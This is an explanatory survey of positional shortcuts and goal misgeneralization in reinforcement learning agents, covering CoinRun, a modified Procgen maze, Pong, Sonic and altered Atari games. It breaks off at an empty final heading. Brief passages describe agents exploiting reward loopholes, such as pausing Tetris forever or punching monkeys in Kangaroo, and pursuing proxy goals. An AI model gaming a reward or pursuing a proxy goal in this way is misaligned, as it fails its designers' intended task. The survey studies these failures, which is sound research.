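# Spatial and positional shortcuts in reinforcement learning agents

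## What a positional shortcut is and how it is detected

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin it had to reach was always at the right end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the right end, still dodging enemies and obstacles.

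An agent has learned a shortcut when it relies on a cue that predicts success in training but is not what the task is about. The shortcut is positional when the cue is a location, a direction or a spatial layout. Agents in maze games have learned positional shortcuts. Robot policies show related failures, although most of those policies learn in a different way from game-playing agents.

### How the agents learn

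In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, which the designer sets to be high when the agent does the task. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, to increase this reward. The reward does not identify which feature of the scene earned it. Ten points at the end of a CoinRun level are consistent with a reward for touching a coin, touching a wall or going right.

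Langosco and colleagues' agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and using that experience to improve it, while limiting how much each update changes the policy.

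The actor and critic share a convolutional network that processes the screen image. A convolutional layer applies each of its small filters in the same way at every position in the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to these channels.

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a set of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Procedural generation means that an algorithm builds each level, one instance of the game, with its own layout, graphics and obstacles. The agent sees each level as an image of 64 by 64 pixels. Training on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution is called domain randomization. The variety is meant to stop agents from memorizing levels, and to a degree it works.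 Agents overfitted badly to small sets, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. But this only helps with things the generator varies. In the CoinRun that Cobbe and colleagues describe, the player starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, and in their basic experiment none of those levels contained evidence that the coin could be elsewhere.

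Most of the robot policies in this literature come from imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, without a reward. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually build VLAs on a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text.

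Shortcuts can arise without a reward as well. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) gives a short derivation for VLAs. Write $v$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action, and let $H$ stand for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose that the image nearly settles which instruction comes with it, so that $H(\ell \mid v) \le \epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$. Then

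$$H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \le \epsilon.$$

Knowing the instruction reduces the uncertainty about the action by at most $\epsilon$, so a policy that ignores the instruction can fit the demonstrations almost as well as one that uses it. If every training scene with a drawer came with the instruction to open the drawer, $\epsilon$ would be zero for those scenes, and a policy that ignored the instruction could fit them equally well.

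### Shortcuts, proxy goals and wrong rewards

The general idea of a shortcut comes from image classification. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the pictures no longer followed that arrangement, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Shape was the intended rule only because the experimenters expected the network to use it.

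*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) defines a shortcut, for robot policies, as an irrelevant feature that both correlates with the relevant one in the training data and is more available to the learning algorithm. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), also on robots, states that more data reduces shortcut learning only if it adds the relevant variation.

With agents, it helps to talk about goals as well as cues. The intended goal is what the designer rewards, and a proxy goal is a different goal that earns nearly the same reward in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The intended goal is "go to the cheese" and a proxy goal is "go to the corner". The corner is the cue, and the mouse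 can pursue the goal of reaching it through any maze, using everything it has learned about walls and dead ends.

An agent can fail in two different ways in a new situation. In a capability failure, the agent no longer acts skilfully. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides with a CoinRun agent whose visual input they corrupted by changing the contrast. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still acts skilfully but pursues a proxy goal, like the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin.

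Goal misgeneralization can be worse than a loss of capability. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it capably and accumulated negative reward, whereas moving at random would usually have scored zero or one.

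Shah and colleagues also define the term more broadly, to cover systems trained without reinforcement learning. In the new situation, the system's behaviour must fit a goal other than the intended one. The system must also be capable of the intended task there, which they take to mean that a little further tuning would make it do that task well. Their definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally, and showing that it does would take a different kind of evidence.

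None of this involves a badly written reward. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it never lost. The fault there was in the specification, and the program did well by the measure it was given. They count such loopholes as shortcuts too, but later work mostly treats them separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies them as "goal misspecification" and uses the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues point out that the score is a practical way to tell the two apart. An agent that exploits a faulty reward scores high on it, whereas the CoinRun agent scored low on a reward that was correct in every level, including the ones with the moved coin.

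A correct reward is not enough to ensure that an agent learns the intended goal, because training may never separate that goal from a proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states that two goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour outside it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues sort individual levels by whether they distinguish the two goals. A level gives no training signal against the proxy goal if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, pursuing the proxy goal loses reward under the intended goal. A maze with the cheese in the usual corner does not distinguish the goals, but moving the cheese elsewhere usually makes it do so.

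### Separating the cue from the goal

Researchers usually test a trained system on new examples from the same source as the training data. This cannot reveal a shortcut, because the coincidence holds in those examples too, so the standard test for shortcuts uses examples in which researchers have deliberately broken the coincidence.

To test for a positional shortcut, the experimenter picks a cue that has coincided with the goal throughout training, such as the right-hand end of the level, and builds new levels where the goal is somewhere else. Ideally, nothing else changes. If the graphics or the kinds of obstacle changed as well, the agent might score badly only because of a capability failure.

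The experimenter then counts how often the agent follows each one, and how often it reaches neither. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this with visual cues. They trained convolutional agents with PPO to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in small mazes, then placed the agents in new mazes with two objects. For each of 276 pairs of objects, they ran 100 episodes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first, and how often 200 steps went by without it reaching either. The agents' behaviour in these unfamiliar mazes was mostly predictable. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, fitted on three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a similar check, with rewards instead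 of counts. In levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the real one, they score the agent as if the proxy were the real goal. A high proxy score, together with good performance in ordinary levels, indicates goal misgeneralization.

The last step is to compare the agent with one that cannot perceive the goal. Without this comparison the counts are hard to interpret, because an agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it when the coin lies on its route. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often an agent would pass through the position of an invisible coin. Only a difference from that rate is a sign that the coin affects where the agent goes.

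A more drastic baseline masks the entire observation. Cobbe and colleagues trained policies this way to find what score is trivially achievable in each game, and in CoinRun it was 5 out of a possible 10. Only the coin earns points, and it is worth 10, so a policy that sees nothing gets it in roughly half the levels. The equivalent test for VLAs removes the instruction, and *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that the models tested kept a substantial part of their performance without it.

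The test is better at ruling out the intended goal than at identifying the proxy. During training in CoinRun, the coin was at the right-hand end and next to a wall, so an agent that skips the moved coin might be heading right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues note this ambiguity, and they needed another experiment that separated another pair of cues to choose between the two explanations.

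### Four paths through a gridworld

So far, someone watching the agent has had to judge whether it "still acts skilfully". Langosco and colleagues also give a formal version of this criterion, which builds on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). One can describe any system as a device, by listing its responses to inputs, or as an agent, by naming what it optimizes. The device description is better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case. On this account, something that runs in circles is a device, and something that takes the shortest route to a distant balloon is an agent.

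To turn this into a number, one asks how probable the observed path $\tau$ is under each kind of description. The agent mixture $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ is an average over possible goals. For each goal it takes the probability that something heading there, with occasional wrong steps, would produce exactly this path. The device mixture $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ is the same kind of average over fixed rules of reaction. In the gridworld, such a rule picks the next move from the type of square straight ahead (empty, wall, start or goal). Both calculations average over all error rates from 0 to 1. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

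$$p(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\rm agt}(\tau)}{p_{\rm agt}(\tau) + p_{\rm dev}(\tau)}.$$

A policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if, in the new environment, it gets low reward and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ is greater on average than $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$.

Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20 by 20 grid, where a goal is a square to reach. They scripted four types of path instead of training a network, modelling the paths on how a policy might behave after training with the goal in one fixed place. The two middle columns give negative logarithms, so a lower figure means the description fits better.

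| Path | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of being goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place; shortest route to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved; shortest route to its old place (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Goal in its usual place, unfamiliar start; random steps (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved; shortest route to its new place (robust) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

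For the misgeneralizing path, the gap between 14.1 and 30 means that the path is about eight million times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. The capability failure imitates a policy that has memorized one route. From an unfamiliar start, it moves at random for 50 steps and reaches the goal only if it happens to cross the route it knows. The agent description's probability of 0.0674 is easy to misread here, because both descriptions fit badly and the device description fits only slightly better (69 against 72). Orseau and colleagues found a similar probability, 0.08, for 100 random steps.

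The probability cannot separate misgeneralization from success, because the first two types of path come from the same policy and differ only in where the intended goal is. The definition's other condition, low reward, does distinguish them, but it is less precise because Langosco and colleagues give no threshold for what counts as low. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that suboptimal performance need not be detrimental, so counting anything short of the best possible score as harmful would be too strict. They draw the line between beneficial and detrimental at the value attained with no agent deployed.

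The larger difficulty, which Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, is that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. They also note that a sensible prior over goals is generally hard to choose. A grid has a few hundred squares that can serve as candidate goals, but a game observed as pixels has no such list. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a different measure, based on how well a policy's actions can be predicted by assuming it pursues a given goal. For CoinRun and the Procgen mazes, Langosco and colleagues relied on the cue-separation test and on observing the agents' behavior.

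## Agents that learn where the goal usually is: CoinRun and the maze

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents perform on levels they have never seen. A level ends when the agent hits an obstacle or touches the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The coin was always at the far right, which did not matter for measuring generalization across layouts.

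### The moved coin

Langosco and colleagues left the coin at the end of each level during training. Their agent played 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. It had no memory and saw only the current frame. After training, it competently reached the end of the level. For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random spot that the player could reach.

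The agent collected the moved coin only when it happened to run or jump into it on its way to the end of the level. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained another agent on the same number of levels for the same number of steps. In one of their test levels, it jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lies in view behind the agent.

Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across ten random seeds, so it was not the product of one odd training run. An earlier write-up, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), reports that a CoinRun agent trained and published by other researchers also ran past the moved coin to the end of the level. That test is less clean because more than the coin's position had changed. Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment that the agent had learned on the original version of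 CoinRun, while the test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version.

### When 2% of the coins move

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the same study, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) examined how much contrary evidence it would take to change what the agent learns. They trained further agents with the coin at a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, then tested all the agents in levels where the coin's position was always random.

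Placing the coin randomly in two per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. A commenter on the 2021 write-up, adamShimi, read the plot as showing a threefold drop in how often the agent missed the coin and went to the end. Placing the coin randomly in more levels reduced the rate further.

The agent had very little to gain from this change. An agent that keeps moving right still hits a randomly placed coin more than half the time (Armstrong and colleagues measured 55.5% for a simple rule of this kind), so when 2% of coins are random, ignoring the coin loses the reward in fewer than 1% of all levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that pursuing a proxy goal stays approximately optimal if the levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare enough, but 2% was evidently not rare enough in CoinRun.

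In the 2021 results, agents trained with more randomly placed coins also died or got stuck more often. adamShimi guessed that these agents had learned to do something more complicated than running right but had not become good at it. The 2022 version of the study instead measures capability failures in the training levels, where the coin is usually still at the end, so it does not establish whether looking for coins in awkward places causes the deaths.

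### Whether the coin has any effect

Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to estimate how often an indifferent agent would hit the coin by accident. Even the agent trained with coins that never moved missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicts, which suggests that it was not completely indifferent to the coin.

Taken at face value, this means that the agent was not completely indifferent to the coin, and that seeing it sometimes led the agent to reach it, though not often enough to call the agent a coin collector. But the result could also come from how Langosco and colleagues counted goal misgeneralization. They included a level only if the agent missed the coin and also reached the end. If a coin in an unfamiliar place made the agent hesitate, get stuck or die more often, the count would fall even if the agent had no attraction to the coin.

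Shah and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the experiment and found no such gap. Their agent, also trained with the coin only at the end, earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. They concluded that it collected coins by bumping into them on its way to the end.

Armstrong and colleagues instead compared their trained agent with a rule that ignores the screen and picks at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, and the rule got it 55.50% of the time. With that many levels, the gap of 3.63 points is too big to be luck, but it need not have anything to do with the coin. The agent avoids monsters and lava and the rule does not, so the agent survives to pass more of the places where a coin might be. Armstrong and colleagues add that their scores differ a good deal from those of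 Langosco and colleagues because the two baselines are different, which a member of that group confirmed to them.

When Armstrong and colleagues retrained an agent to go after the coin, it reached 71.70%, only about 16 points above an agent that ignores the coin. All three results are compatible with the coin having at most a weak effect on the agent. Whether that effect is weak or zero may depend on the training method, since Shah and colleagues used a different algorithm and network.

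### Heading right or heading for the wall

Langosco and colleagues tested the critic and the actor separately to find out whether the agent was following a direction or heading for the end wall.

In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco tracked the critic's estimate of future reward through a single episode in which the coin had been moved. They thought it plausible, though not certain, that the estimate reacted to the coin. It rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall. In the 2022 study, which used 950 images, the critic's estimate did not depend on whether the coin was visible, and it was highest at the end wall.

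To test the actor, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An actor trying to reach the wall should stop there, or at least stay close. The actor walked straight through in all 114 trials, so the true rate of exceptions is probably below 3%.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent's critic learned a location as its proxy, the wall at the end of the level, while its actor learned a direction, to the right. In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco had still described both as favouring the same proxy over the coin. The two can differ because, although they share most of a network, the agent does not use the critic's estimate to pick a move. The algorithm uses the estimate only during training, to measure whether a move turned out better or worse than expected.

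The two jobs also call for different information, which is a plausible reason for the split. The training algorithm discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a 10-point coin 100 steps away is worth

$$10 \times 0.999^{100} \approx 9.05$$

points now. The danger of dying on the way lowers the value further. To estimate it well, the critic needs a sign of how close the end is, and the wall is a large and reliable one. The actor can do without that sign, because going right is good advice at nearly every point in a CoinRun level, whether the end is near or far.

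The critic's estimate showed no effect of the coin in these tests. If Langosco and colleagues' agent did pick up more coins than an indifferent one would, the cause would have to be how the actor responds to the coin.

### The replication with a spread of coin positions

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the reinforcement learning algorithm V-MPO instead of PPO, and gave their network a memory. They had almost 100 million levels available for training, averaged their results over ten seeds and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes. The agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level still went to the end. Their videos show it dodging monsters and obstacles along the way, until the episode runs out of time and it scores zero. So neither PPO nor the lack of a memory explains the original result.

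Langosco and colleagues had scattered a few training coins anywhere in the level and left the rest at the end. Shah and colleagues instead placed every coin somewhere within a stretch at the right-hand end, setting its horizontal position and letting it drop until it landed on something solid.

Varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to learn to go for the coin itself. It then fetched coins anywhere in the level, including the first 80%, where it had never seen one.

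This change may be larger than it sounds. Coins were spread over the last fifth of every level, so an agent running to the end by the usual route would often miss the coin. Throughout training, the agent therefore encountered levels where reaching the end did not mean getting the coin. In Langosco and colleagues' 2% experiment, levels like this were rare, but the coin could be very far from the end. Both kinds of variation worked in CoinRun, but the experiments don't show which would work better for a given amount of variation, because the training methods also differed.

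### Cheese in the top right corner

A failure in a maze is harder to blame on the game than the failure in CoinRun, because an agent can play CoinRun simply by running right, but no single direction leads through a maze.

Langosco and colleagues modified Procgen's maze game, in which a mouse has to find a piece of cheese, so that the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. The idea came from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. The game builds a new maze for each level with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two open squares. The agent saw the whole maze at once.

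When Langosco and colleagues then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the empty top right corner. Its skill at solving mazes had clearly carried over, because the mazes were new and each needed its own sequence of turns.

In these mazes, as in basic CoinRun, position had been a perfectly reliable guide to the reward during training. Langosco and colleagues then made it less reliable by training a series of agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region at the top right. They increased the region's size, measured as the length of its side, from 1 to 16 cells. On the full 25-by-25 grid, including walls, a region of size 5 covers 4% of the area and one of size 16 covers about 41%.

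As the region where the cheese could appear in training grew, the agents performed better in mazes with the cheese anywhere. But they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues call somewhat surprising, given that in CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels made a large difference.

One likely reason is that agents in the region series never saw cheese far from the corner. In the 2% experiment, a few coins could be anywhere in the level, and some were far from the end. In the maze, an agent could always head for the top right first and look for the cheese once it got there. The two games differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove the explanation.

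### What the agent from the 5 by 5 region does

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one agent from this series much more closely in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The agent had trained with cheese in the 5 by 5 corner region, and they watched it in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere. They chose only mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top right corner, because otherwise the cheese might lie on the way to the corner.

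The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner, but it did not reliably go for the cheese. In some mazes it went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

Mini and colleagues then used three distances to try to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. A simple statistical model using these distances was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese.

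The last of the three distances, the straight-line distance to the cheese, predicted the agent's choice even after Mini and colleagues had allowed for the number of steps. This is odd because the agent cannot walk through walls, so an agent weighing up effort should care about the number of steps. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that looked close on the screen, even if the walk was long. More than a dozen agents trained with other cheese regions showed mostly the same pattern.

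### Whether the agent made a mistake

One could fairly object that the CoinRun agent did nothing wrong, because the coin was always at the end of the level during training. On this view, the only mistake was the experimenters' assumption that a coin is more obviously a goal than a wall.

Koch and colleagues concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to single out the coin under those conditions. They reply that this is what makes the problem hard, and that more complicated tasks are also likely to contain such coincidences.

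The growing-region mazes show more directly that a positional shortcut can survive without a perfect coincidence between the goal and its location. Once the cheese could be anywhere in a 5 by 5 region, an agent that went to the exact corner and stopped would have got no reward in many levels. The training reward therefore distinguished the cheese from the corner square, but the agents still relied on location when the cheese was further away. Langosco and colleagues also saw an imperfect proxy persist in a game with keys and chests.

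The agent may have learned the rule "go to the corner region, then take the cheese you find there", which fits all of those training levels and much of what Mini and colleagues saw. If so, it still did not go against its training. The series shows that the agent kept position as part of its rule after position alone was no longer enough, which is a weaker claim than that it ignored evidence about what the task was.

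That argument is weaker for the 2% experiment in CoinRun, because some of the training levels had coins far from the end, and the agent lost its reward if it ran past them. Most of the improvement came at 2%, but some agents still ran past coins in the test. That was a mistake by the standard of their own training reward, although it had reduced that reward very little.

### Whether "goal" is the right word

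The other common objection is that the word "goal" suggests something the agent is trying to bring about, and a tendency to press the right-hand button does not seem to fit that description.

CoinRun supports this objection. Koch and colleagues themselves describe moving right as a proxy in "action space", meaning that it concerns what the agent does rather than what it is trying to reach. Armstrong and colleagues' blind rule, which has no goal, collected nearly as many coins as the trained agent. The permeable wall test also supports the objection. It ruled out the wall as the actor's target, but an agent that keeps going past the end of the level does not seem to have any destination. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online post about which goals agents pick up by default, points out that "always travel to the right" and "go to the end of the level" are the same only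 when the agent starts on the left and the level ends on the right. Once the agent could pass through the wall, the two differed, and it kept moving right.

Researchers who still call this a "goal" use the word in a modest sense. Koch and colleagues take their definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it will do. Like Shah and colleagues, they do not require an internal representation of the goal. By that standard, even describing the agent as trying to move right helps somewhat, because it explains why the agent jumps gaps and avoids enemies in arrangements it has never met. Armstrong and colleagues show a level in which their trained agent stays stuck on the left, short of a group of monsters that it would have run into if it had simply kept pressing right.

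The case for the word is much stronger in the maze. The agent reaches the top right corner of mazes it has never seen, even when it has to go left or down for a while on the way. No single list of button presses would work for all of them. Saying "It is going to the corner" lets us predict its behavior without a separate description for every maze. adamShimi made the related point in 2021 that getting to the corner seems significantly more complex than always moving right.

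Brown and Young's more recent experiments add some indirect support. Their maze agents showed consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in the training required this. When an agent trained to reach one object was trained further on another, it still favoured features of the first, even ones that the second did not share. A reflex tied to the latest training task would not produce this behaviour. But those agents had learned to pursue colours and shapes, so the result does not show that a preference for a place works the same way.

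Mini and colleagues also describe their agent as having several goals that depend on the context, with the goal of reaching the cheese taking over when the cheese looks close. This fits the behaviour better than a single goal of reaching the corner, but it partly supports the sceptics, because the more conditions a goal needs before it predicts what the agent does, the more it resembles a list of responses to what is on the screen.

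## Agents that follow scoreboards, scenery, other objects or colour

Agents in other games have learned to rely on a timer, an opponent's paddle, the colour of a wall, or an object that usually comes before the reward, rather than on the goal's usual place. A paddle or a cloud is a positional cue because it is useful for where it is on the screen. Colours and displayed numbers are not positional, although they can indicate a position, as when a wall colour marks a particular room. In all these cases, the cue was mostly correlated with the task during training.

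### A timer and passing clouds

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog and tested them on 11 others. The agents earned reward for moving forward through each level. Saliency maps, which shade the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures.

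The timer advances as the agent gets further, and the background slides backwards as the character moves forwards, so both correlate with progress. A cloud in the background is a positional cue because its place on the screen indicates how far the character has moved. The timer stays in a fixed place, so the relevant cue is the number it displays.

Song and colleagues followed up the maps with two experiments. In the first, they trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target, a reward of 5,000. In the second, they trained agents on the full picture with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. Average reward in the unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation across repeated runs was 40.

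The scoreboard-only agent shows that the scoreboard is enough to succeed in training, but an agent that sees the whole picture might still ignore it. The improvement after a black rectangle covered the scoreboard is better evidence, because hiding the scoreboard should not help an agent that was making good use of it. But the gain was only about 10%, and the agents still scored far below 5,000 on the new levels, so the scoreboard explains at most part of the shortfall.

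Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested a trained agent that played Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The agent's saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as its own character. The researchers altered the score during play, for example by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. Every alteration changed how much reward the agent collected over the first 1,000 steps, typically because the agent died early. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats a route sees the same score at the same point each time. Atrey and colleagues suggest the agent may have learned something like a lookup table from scores to moves.

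### Useful features and decoration

Song and colleagues use the term observational overfitting for an agent's reliance on parts of its observations that are irrelevant to how the environment works. They model it by writing the observation in level $\theta$ as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big),$$

where $s$ is the underlying state of the game, such as the positions of the character and the monsters. The function $f$ turns the state into useful features in the same way in every level. The function $g_\theta$ turns it into decoration, in a way that differs from level to level, and $h$ combines the two into one observation. The decoration depends on $s$ as well, which is why it is tempting: within a single level, the clouds are a perfectly good guide to where the character is. If levels differ only in their decoration, a policy that ignores it earns the same reward in all of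 them.

Song and colleagues first studied a simple control problem, the linear quadratic regulator, in which everything is linear and the best action is $Ps$ for some known matrix $P$. The agent does not see $s$ itself. It sees $W_c s$, which is the useful part, and $W_\theta s$, which is the decoration, and either part is enough to recover $s$. With just one training level, every policy of the form

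$$a = \alpha P W_c^\top (W_c s) + (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s)$$

produces exactly the right action, whatever the value of $\alpha$, because each product $W^\top W$ is the identity. In a new level with a different $W_\theta$, the second term comes out wrong, and only the policy with $\alpha = 1$ still works. The training reward gives no reason to prefer it. For a simplified, one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a random start cannot remove the unwanted term.

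In their experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative dimensions. Adding more linear layers to the policy narrowed the gap, even though a stack of linear layers can only compute what a single linear layer can. So a network's design affects how much it relies on decoration, even when the design doesn't change what the network can represent.

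Song and colleagues found a similar effect in convolutional networks that were shown only the decoration, which forces a network to memorize each level. NatureCNN, the smallest of the three networks, could memorize 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA could memorize 2 but not 5, and an enlarged IMPALA could not memorize even 2. The ranking is reversed on unseen CoinRun levels, where the enlarged IMPALA does best and NatureCNN worst. One limit of the model is that it keeps the decoration in a fixed part of the observation, whereas in Sonic the scenery moves around among the things that matter.

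### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, the agent and a computer opponent hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent can therefore tell how high the ball is by looking at the opponent's paddle. It may have a reason to prefer the paddle, because the ball flickers on screen.

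Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut using agents whose decisions people can read. These agents receive a list of the on-screen objects and the relations between them, and choose a move with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

An ordinary convolutional agent has no such tree to read, so Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing. Both kinds of agent dropped to about the level of random play. A readable agent trained without the opponent's position did well whether or not the opponent was visible, so the game was still playable.

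Hiding a paddle also makes the picture unfamiliar, which could itself lower an agent's score. A second test mostly avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but still while the ball travels towards the agent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this test on agents from six training methods in Pong, where scores go from −21 to 21. Agents from five of the methods relied on the opponent's paddle, and their scores fell from between 5 and 20 in the normal game to between −13 and −18. Agents from the sixth, IMPALA, an actor-critic method that shares its name with the network it uses, fell only from 9 to 6.

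This is a positional shortcut because the cue is an object's height, but that height changes from moment to moment, unlike the fixed corner in the maze. Delfosse and colleagues think the agent has learned a different goal, following the opponent's paddle. The scores alone do not establish this, because an inability to return the ball looks more like a capability failure. To show a proxy goal, one would want to know whether the agent keeps its own paddle level with the motionless opponent's.

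### Easier games that agents lose

Blüml and colleagues made changes like this to 17 Atari games by overwriting values in the game's memory. Most of the changes were meant to make the game easier, or at least no harder. To check, they had about 130 people each learn one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then play both the original and a changed version. People scored higher on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games, while agents' scores fell sharply in most of them.

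The table gives some of the scores before and after a change. DQN is an older method that learns to estimate the value of each possible action.

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Fishing Derby: fish on different sides | 32 → −90 | 41 → −98 | 34 → 27 |
| Boxing: players' positions swapped | 92 → 47 | 99 → 57 | 94 → 94 |
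| Boxing: agent's player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: enemies removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

The first three rows involve positional changes. The Space Invaders result for DQN is the most striking, because people often don't notice a three-pixel shift. IMPALA performed fairly well under these three changes, but not with the red boxer. A new maze layout in Ms. Pac-Man also cut its score from 3,652 to 631, although people did worse with that change too.

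Blüml and colleagues go a little too far in arguing that if an agent's score collapses when a game has become no harder, the agent must have been choosing its actions for the wrong reasons. An agent that has never seen a red boxer may fail to recognize it, and people who have seen boxers of many colours have an advantage that has nothing to do with those 15 minutes of practice. The tests show that the agents depended on something the change removed, but except in Pong, where Delfosse and colleagues had already identified the cue, they usually do not show what it was. In Freeway, for example, where the agent guides a chicken across a road, it is unclear why stopping the traffic should make DQN fail completely.

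The problem in Kangaroo is probably a badly chosen reward. The player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys is worth more points in total. Agents learn to stay at the bottom and punch. Without monkeys, they can't do anything they were ever rewarded for.

### Backgrounds that identify a level

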